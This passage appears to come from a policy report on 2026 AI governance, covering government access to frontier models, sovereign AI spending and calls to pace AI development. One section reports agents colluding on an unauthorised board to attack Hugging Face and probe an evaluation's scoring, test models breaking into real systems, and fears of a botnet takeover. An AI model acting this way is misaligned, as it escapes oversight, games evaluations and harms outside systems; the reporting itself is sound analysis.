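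Britain has so far had access to models earlier than the EU, because its arrangement lets willing developers share them before they are on the market. The EU's power to obtain access is more dependable but usually starts later.

### Models still inside the companies

Britain sees some models during internal deployment, but only briefly and apparently only when a release is near. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By OpenAI's definition, a critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had therefore measured Astra's capabilities at least 27 days before releasing it.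 If the Cabinet Office's "last week" was exact, AISI tested Astra around the end of that period. AISI may have had earlier access that the government did not mention.

No foreign government has disclosed regular access to models that a developer keeps for its own use. In *AI 2027*, a promise to share models before deployment covers only external deployment, and that loophole remains open in practice. Tests prompted by an upcoming launch do not happen if the developer decides not to release the model.

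A short test before release can also miss what a company learns from using the model. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before deploying Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A foreign tester with four days and a copy of the model would have had little chance of seeing it.

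METR, a private American non-profit that evaluates AI models, got the closest outside look at internal AI use when it examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Foreign governments cannot check the evidence behind this published conclusion.

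### What a lag of some months costs

METR also publishes the best-known measure of how quickly models improve, which is based on their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of leading public models doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a government whose best model is *t* months old is behind by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6), which is about 1.8 at three months, 3.2 at six and 10 at twelve.

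The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks with checkable answers. On this trend, a model three months older would have a time horizon of about 15 hours, and a model a year older would have one of less than three hours.

ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's first selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026), and that delay gives the factor of 1.8. But the formula applies to the best model a government has, and by then ENISA also had GPT-6 Astra, which was about a week old, so the factor was about 1.05. The main harm from the wait was that ENISA could not learn what Mythos 5 could do to European systems while others were already using it.

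The lag formula behind these factors uses METR's doubling time but not its time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the factor for a twelve-month lag between 8 and 13.

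However, equal multiples of task length do not always mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relation is more regular outside that range, so the problem matters less for today's models than for those of 2024.

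The larger doubt is whether the trend holds outside METR's largely software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times Google's. If that ratio were constant, a lag would matter just as much, because the old model's horizon and the new one's would shrink by the same factor. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts, and in that case a lag matters less in everyday work than the formula implies. Judgement is another weak point. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

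For cyber defence, AISI's trend may be the better guide. In February it estimated that the cyber time horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.6 during a three-month lag, 2.4 during a six-month lag and 5.9 during a twelve-month lag. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, so these figures are probably too low.

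Performance on a particular task can jump even when the overall trend is smooth. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in late June and released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and METR's rate implies only about a 1.5-fold increase over that period. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A government that tested its networks with the older model in August could have concluded that they were safe and been wrong within weeks.

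METR's trend also leaves out unreleased models. A government that receives every model on its release day has no lag by this measure, but it is still behind the developer. With Astra, it would have been at least 27 days behind, which is a factor of about 1.2 on the public trend, if that trend also holds inside the companies.

### How far "outdated" fits

Open-weight models are a practical standard for judging whether a supplied model is outdated, since any government can download them. In July AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. AISI put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025, but warned that open models might not match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A supplied model much more than seven months old would therefore give a government little beyond what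 it could download itself.

None of the models that ENISA or AISI is known to have received in 2026 was as old as the "obsolete models" in *AI 2027*. Mythos 5 comes closest, because its successor had been out for nine days when the Commission announced ENISA's access. In the spring, the EU complained that it had no access to Mythos at all. Five months after the launch of Mythos Preview, it received a newer model than the one it had first asked for. Britain mostly received current models, but it did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release.

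Most other governments had no evaluator access to Mythos Preview when it launched. Some can learn indirectly through Britain. AISI agreed in May to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on working together on the safety of advanced AI. But findings arrive later than models. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

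Anthropic had announced Mythos 5.1 publicly, and British officials knew that AISI had not received it. Nobody misled either body in September the way officials mislead the allies in *AI 2027*, but a model that a company had never announced could still surprise a government.

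## How governments tried to depend less on American models

A government with poor access to American models can demand a pause or try to depend on those models less. In 2026 governments paid for their own models and computing power, considered Chinese open-weight models, pooled resources with one another, and used things the United States needs as bargaining leverage. Much of this began before the June order that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's strongest models. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* noted that European leaders were already worried about depending on American technology, and Britain had announced a new hardware plan days before the order. The order gave supporters of such programmes a much stronger argument. While the models were still offline, the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* argued that a country that rents its AI from abroad leaves someone else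 holding "the off switch".

### Domestic models and computing power

On 29 October, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere, a Toronto firm that builds AI models for businesses and governments. Carney said that sovereignty now depends on the ability to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). In return for the investment, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada and, by 2030, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there. The government will pay in stages and check Cohere's progress against these commitments. The stake is part of a funding round that Cohere says could reach $7 billion (Potter, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*,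 2026). The private investors include Nvidia, an American chip designer.

The European Union focused on computing power. On 30 July the Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The EU and its member states are offering up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes private investors will add €20 billion. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe" (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Seven sites would more than double the capacity of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres.

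Only about €1 billion of the €30 billion for Europe's seven planned AI gigafactories had been committed when bidding opened, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the fullest recent study of these programmes, also found that the public commitment had shrunk since the EU announced the plan in February 2025.

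Japan is focusing more narrowly on models for robots, factories, transport and health care. A government agency chose Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, to develop them, and Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. South Korea supports several groups of companies competing to build a national model. Its science ministry counted eight Korean models among the world's notable releases of 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Brookings considers that striking given the resources involved, though the Korean models do not match the best.

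Britain's £1.1 billion hardware plan includes a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that Keir Starmer, launching the government's technology plans, described a "third path" on which British companies would start, grow and stay in the country while the government made sure that "we are sovereign". A separate £500 million programme, Sovereign AI, gives start-ups time on national supercomputers. Each can receive up to 1 million GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip that trains most AI models), as much as a European gigafactory with 100,000 chips would use in ten hours. One of the start-ups, Cosine, is using its time for a model that customers such as banks could run entirely on their own systems, according to City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*.

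In India, the order set off a debate about spending far more on its own AI. Two days after the order, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) described proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year. That is about twenty times the annual budget of India's existing programme, the IndiaAI Mission, which has about $1.25 billion over five years. The government had not decided to create the fund.

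### The sums beside American spending

Brookings cites an estimate that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026. These companies also own many of the data centres that other AI developers rent.

| Government | Programme | Public money | Time the five companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Stake in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | Less than a day |
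| Britain | AI hardware plan | £1.1 billion | Less than a day |
| India | Proposed annual fund | $5 billion a year | Under three days |
| European Union and member states | Gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | Six days |

The comparison is rough because the companies' investments serve customers all over the world and some of the money has nothing to do with AI. But most of the government programmes will run for several years, so comparing annual spending would make the governments look worse. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, far more than the C$2 billion the Canadian government has committed to computing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

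Even the full €30 billion for the gigafactories equals about eighteen days of the five companies' spending. None of these programmes is large enough to produce a frontier model by outspending American developers, so they would need much cheaper methods or a narrower goal such as Japan's.

### Chinese open-weight models

A government can download a strong Chinese model for almost nothing and run it on its own machines, where neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. The June order made this option more attractive, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments might conclude they should not build their future on American AI. Some participants in India's June debate called for the country to embrace open models instead of building everything itself.

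In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, released a version of its model for South-East Asian languages built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The programme focused on regional languages, since Alibaba had already done the expensive general training.

Estimates of what a government gives up by depending less on American models vary. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. In June, The Economist wrote in *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026) that China was probably about a year behind the United States. At METR's doubling rate, a model with the lag AISI estimated could do tasks a quarter to half as long as the best models can, and a model a year behind could do tasks a tenth as long. AISI's figure is the better guide for a government choosing a model now, at least for cyber work,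 because it comes from tests of published models.

Chinese models also suit some uses much better than others. Brookings expects regulators, security services and insurers to reject a Chinese system that controls an electricity grid or a hospital, whatever its price. The same government might accept one for translating documents or writing routine software. The government would still need chips to run the model, and improvements would depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish model weights.

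The low price also weakens the case for building general-purpose models domestically. Brookings argues that middle powers, influential states that do not build leading frontier models, should adapt an existing open model where they can do so safely rather than build an equivalent for symbolic reasons. It recommends open-weight models as a fallback in case a supplier restricts access to a closed one.

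### Pooling among middle powers

Canada and Germany have gone furthest in combining their efforts. Cohere announced in April that it would merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha, and the German retail group Schwarz is investing alongside the Canadian government (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). Carney announced the government's stake in Cohere as he welcomed EU leaders to a summit in Montreal. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, promoted the alliance with Germany at a conference in September (Hogg, 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*).

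Britain began by announcing cooperation on AI security, which costs far less than training a shared model. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. She added that this should not weaken Britain's close relationship with Washington, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

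Proposals differ on what countries should share. Brookings proposes that countries pool whatever needs scale, including large training runs, computing power and testing, while each keeps control of how it uses the results. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that countries should form partnerships around complementary strengths because AI independence is out of reach. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that Britain and Canada focus on deploying AI together, because neither has the scale to do it well alone.

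The Brookings plan faces the largest obstacle, a lack of money. By its own estimate, a credible joint effort even in industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and existing European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. The EU could borrow more, but its member states would have to unanimously approve parts of the necessary budget. They also compete to host the data centres and to have their own company become the champion.

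Washington may object too. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. The draft says countries cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was apparently a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation, but the wording could also cover a club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so the draft is evidence only of what some officials wanted.

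### Bargaining with equipment, sites and markets

American AI depends on foreign suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. South Korean companies lead in high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data quickly, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. In principle, these countries could make their exports conditional on access to American models.

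Brookings advises against threatening to withhold exports. Washington could retaliate by restricting chip exports, tightening the terms of cloud services or raising tariffs. Some American export rules already cover foreign-made equipment that contains American technology. A threat would also hurt the country that made it, because its companies want the sales. Brookings treats mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint.

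The EU's conduct in June fits that advice. At the end of the month, after overcoming initial French opposition, it joined Pax Silica, choosing closer cooperation on supply chains with the government that had issued the order. The order had only just ended or was still in force at the time.

Gulf states have obtained chips by offering land, energy and capital. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates agreed to finance data centres of at least equal size in America. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each allowance was for more chips than Noetra's planned cluster. But the approvals came with security conditions, and both companies will need Washington's permission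 to buy more.

Hosting a data centre does not by itself give a government much control over the models inside it. Meta, for instance, will own the Alberta site. The host government could regulate or tax the building and cut its power in an emergency, but it could not make an American developer hand over a model.

The European market is another asset, and the EU has already used access to it to change how large American technology companies behave. Brookings also proposes that governments commit to buying AI for hospitals, railways and power grids from one another's suppliers. This would give those suppliers steady income and data from real use, but it would also exclude American companies from some contracts, which could start a trade dispute.

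### Britain after the McMahon Act

The Economist compared the June order with the McMahon Act of 1946. Britain had shared its early nuclear research with the United States during the war, but the act ended American nuclear cooperation with all foreign countries, including Britain. Full cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had built its own bomb. Supporters of domestic AI conclude that the United States shares with allies who can do without its help.

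The comparison fails in three ways. Britain could produce its own plutonium, whereas almost every programme described here needs American-designed chips. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked in the same article why an administration that had refused allies Fable would let them buy enough chips to train a copy. A bomb also keeps its deterrent value for decades, while a model that equals today's best would be well behind within a year. Finally, the break in nuclear cooperation lasted twelve years, while the order lasted eighteen days. Helen Toner of Georgetown University thought Washington could not sustain such a ban for long, because American AI companies employ so many foreigners in research.

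### Is a weaker domestic model worth having?

A mediocre domestic model probably helps with continuity of service, because a ministry that runs its own can keep working when a foreign supplier withdraws a better one. Shortages are a second reason to own computing power. Judith Dada, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, told the New Statesman (2026) that Europeans might one day be unable to get or afford the AI that cures diseases, because world demand for computing power had outgrown supply. Domestic data centres would help in that case even if they ran somebody else's model.

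Depending less on American models is harder in cyber defence. *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (University of Surrey, 2026) describes a white paper which argues that the risk of losing access threatens Britain's ability to protect its critical infrastructure, because AI is increasingly important to both attackers and defenders. A domestic model that trails by a year would not solve this, because capabilities can change within months. GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra could little more than two months later.

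Cohere also probably gives Canada little bargaining power over access to American frontier models. It gives Canada an alternative for handling sensitive documents, which may help in negotiating a price, but an American company has little reason to trade access to a frontier model for access to a weaker one. Critics argue that the money has better uses. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Canadian-controlled computing capacity will be smaller and probably more expensive than rented American capacity, and that money spent on it can't go toward helping businesses use AI.

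Critics also object that each national programme adds a competitor to an already dangerous race. But a model too weak to matter puts little pressure on the leading developers, so the complaints about weakness and racing cannot both apply fully to the same programme. The complaint about weakness currently fits Cohere and Noetra better. The complaint about racing would apply to a joint programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars if it aimed at general-purpose models. Brookings directs its proposed coalition towards industrial AI, where it would compete mostly with China.

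### What governments would lose in a pause

A government that has already spent money on AI has a reason to oppose a halt, but the strength of that reason depends on what it bought. Canada will own part of a developer whose value depends on building "far more advanced models", so a broad halt would directly reduce the value of its stake. The EU is buying computing power, which could still run existing models for hospitals and companies if nobody were allowed to train new ones. It would therefore lose less, unless the halt also restricted data centres.

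A government's support for a pause can also depend on the capability level at which it applies. If a pause stopped only models more capable than today's best, Cohere and the Korean developers could keep improving while the leading American developers could not. A government that had invested in catching up might then favour the pause, for much the same reason that China does in *AI 2027*. If the limit were low enough to stop its own developers too, it would lose its investment and stay behind. Spending on domestic models therefore does not always turn governments against a pause, but it does make them more likely to argue over where the limit should be.

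A government that relies on Chinese open-weight models has spent little, and in a pause it would keep the models it had downloaded and lose only the next versions. It would therefore lose less than Canada would. It also has less to complain about at a summit, since Washington cannot cut off its access completely.

Pooling can favor a pause or work against it, depending on what countries share. Countries that share testing gain people who can judge whether models are dangerous, and they have no product to protect. If they share a large training run instead, they all have a stake in finishing it and more influence over any negotiation.

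The countries that supply chipmaking machines, memory and materials have the most mixed incentives. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan earn money from the construction of AI data centres, and a halt that reduced chip orders would hurt some of their largest companies. But AI developers cannot expand for long without these supplies, so the three countries could do more than most to enforce a halt.

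## The AI companies' calls to slow down and the first government replies

In 2026, Anthropic asked for ways to slow AI development, followed by more than 1,100 employees of the leading developers and then by Anthropic's chief executive. None of the three calls was for an immediate halt, though several headlines gave that impression. President Trump replied that the United States was ahead and should stay there. The roles are almost reversed in the scenario *AI 2027*, where the leading company's executives talk the President out of a pause by asking why anyone would stop while winning.

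### Anthropic's June statement

On 4 June, eight days before the Commerce Department cut off foreign users, Anthropic published a post about AI systems that may soon be able to improve themselves. The company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). The extra time would allow society and alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend) to catch up.

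Under Anthropic's conditions, several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. A company that stopped alone would only let its rivals get ahead. Anthropic did not name China as a required participant when it stated these conditions, but a reading from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part. Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reports that the trigger for a halt would be AI improving itself faster than society can manage the risks.

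For verification, Anthropic pointed to the inspection regimes that states have built for other complex technologies, but it acknowledged four serious difficulties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* added a fifth and called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic had no mechanism ready and planned to spend the following months discussing one with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other developers.

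Much of the press turned this into a demand to stop. Fortune's headline for Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, continued "and urges a global pause on development". SiliconANGLE went further with *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The summary under CNA's headline, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), contradicted it by listing the conditions. Arab News kept the "if" in its headline, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic calls for global coordination to pause frontier AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if other developers joined and everyone could check compliance.

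Five days after the statement, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The releases were consistent with the statement, which did not call for an immediate pause. Under its terms, nobody stops until the others do.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published in late July, made the more limited request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, from staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. The total later reached 1,171.

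The letter does not require anyone to slow down yet. The signatories want the option to do so because the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argue that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They say the technical and political tools needed to check compliance do not exist, and the purpose of their request is to get those tools built.

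The signatories' positions matter more than their number. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Dario Amodei. Some signatories wanted to go further than the common text. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that the world must coordinate to slow the race because no single developer is willing to stop.

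The signatories addressed only the US government, although the effort would be international. Christian Ryan, an Anthropic employee, signed "as a foreign national" and called a US-backed effort existential for everyone. A month earlier, the Commerce Department's order had barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the company's newest models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR investigated and published its findings that August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed more at finding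 out how the evaluation was scored than at stealing the answers.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the agents' coordination alarmed people in the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. That description may be a little strong, since METR's figures suggest that several hundred agents on the board took no part. But it is still serious that 700 agents joined an attack no human had ordered.

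Other companies had similar problems. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing.

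In his September essay, Amodei gives the break-in as one of two reasons he changed his mind. The break-in cannot explain Anthropic's June statement, which came before it. The employees do not mention the break-in in their letter, which is about automated research.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, which is known as recursive self-improvement. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm more capable than the one at Hugging Face, with equally bad aims, could take over the internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

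The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuous access of the kind an employee has. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and called on governments to require it of other companies.
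2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, and take the problem of verification seriously.

So Anthropic promised to accept oversight whether or not other companies did. Those steps include no promise to slow down alone, because the limits on speed depend on the other companies. Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In this report's terms, he was asking for oversight first and a slowdown second. This scheme is looser than the one in June, because companies in democracies could begin before China agreed to anything. But in a later passage, quoted in *Beijing hits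 back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), Amodei says that pacing the whole world "will require cooperation with China".

Amodei thought pausing AI made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that today's models are worth studying, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

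Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he called employee-like access for evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would offer it too. His promise covers only the first step. He agreed that the companies "need to pace the frontier" but did not say by how much. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the essay.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice stopped some work on its own. In August it committed to a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, in response to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had argued before then that it would not need to pause as long as its safeguards were followed, but it later disclosed that it had also halted training in some environments. It wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed computer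 environments meant to contain a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

In the second, broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains frontier models with no live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

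These pauses show that a company can stop without waiting for its rivals, at least when it has a particular fault to repair. They are weak evidence about whether a company would accept a lasting slowdown. They took less than four weeks in total, whereas Amodei hopes for a slowdown of a year or two, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Washington's answer

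Trump responded the day after the essay appeared, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins." He said there could be guardrails but named none, and blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He also called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and described himself as the only guardrail AI needed, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026).

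Others in Washington were less dismissive. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted some safety measures and proposed "one big meeting" with the industry, though he shared Trump's fear of losing the lead to China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, said Congress should act now to slow development, but neither he nor Johnson offered a concrete measure. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the executives that they set the pace and could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence.

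Two weeks later, Trump had dinner with Amodei but still opposed a slowdown, arguing that strict rules could let China overtake the United States (Kitson, 2026, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*). But he then signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" with six AI companies, which committed to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 30 September 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

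The administration had moved towards the first of Amodei's steps within three weeks, but it still opposed the second step's limits on the pace of development. A government can learn from an audit that a company is moving too fast, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to slow the company down.

### Beijing's two replies, and Europe

China's first public reactions were hostile. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" when asked about the essay on 14 September.

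The objection was mainly to the terms of a slowdown. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, said Beijing would ask what cooperation would consist of if Washington wanted help with safety while denying China computing power. In *AI 2027*, China wants a treaty because it is behind and expects to fall further behind. A slowdown that left the chip controls in place would preserve much of that disadvantage.

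The essay, in which an American executive argued for less AI to reach China, also came at a bad time. Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, which China's commerce ministry denied. That same weekend, Xi Jinping offered the BRICS group of emerging economies wider access to AI at its summit in New Delhi. He proposed an open-source AI initiative and offered to set up a shared AI community for members, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026).

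Guo was more conciliatory on the Tuesday. Asked about the American calls to slow down, he said it was important to strengthen AI safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find the solution, and that China regarded the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Chinese authorities had published a new version of their AI safety framework the day before. Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace in either reply. He had good reason to leave the question open, because Xi was due to meet Trump on 24 September.

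The Associated Press quoted officials in Washington and Beijing in its main reports on the replies, but none from the European Commission or the British government. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, described "mixed reactions from global policymakers" who were struggling to agree on how to balance safety and innovation.

Amodei had asked little of either the EU or Britain. The limits in his second step would fall almost entirely on American companies, and Europe has few frontier developers. The first step was closer to the EU's powers, because the AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Britain's AI Security Institute had just been left without access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, so Britain had more to gain from evaluators with a right to be inside the companies. But Amodei's example of an evaluator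 was METR, a private American group, and its work at Anthropic would not by itself give a foreign government anything to examine.

### Who gains from a slower race

A common limit on speed tends to keep companies in the order they held when it began, because the leader needs less effort to stay ahead and the others have fewer chances to overtake it. Amodei's authorship of the essay therefore made some readers suspicious. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September Anthropic was winning the AI race, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry can be trusted to restrain itself. In a summary of his argument, *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he remarks that Amodei was not worried enough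 to delay the share sale.

Amodei said one merit of coordinated pacing was that it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He probably meant to reassure companies and officials who feared a slowdown, but his statement also helped the critics, who object to preserving those advantages.

Amodei's fullest reply came at the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a leading company can do more than a trailing one to move others towards safer practices, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also outlines legislation, which would apply to Anthropic too, that would require evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

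This explains why Amodei thinks Anthropic's lead is useful, but it does not show that a slowdown would preserve that lead. Still, self-interest is a poor explanation for everything that happened. The Associated Press reported that AI shares plunged on the Monday after the essay, and Anthropic was about to sell shares of its own. Altman endorsed pacing even though, by Karpf's account, OpenAI was losing to Anthropic and so had the most to fear from a slowdown that froze the companies' positions. Self-interest could still explain his support if OpenAI needed time to catch up, or if a slowdown would help all the large developers against smaller ones, but a theory that allows for all these motives can explain support from a company in any position.

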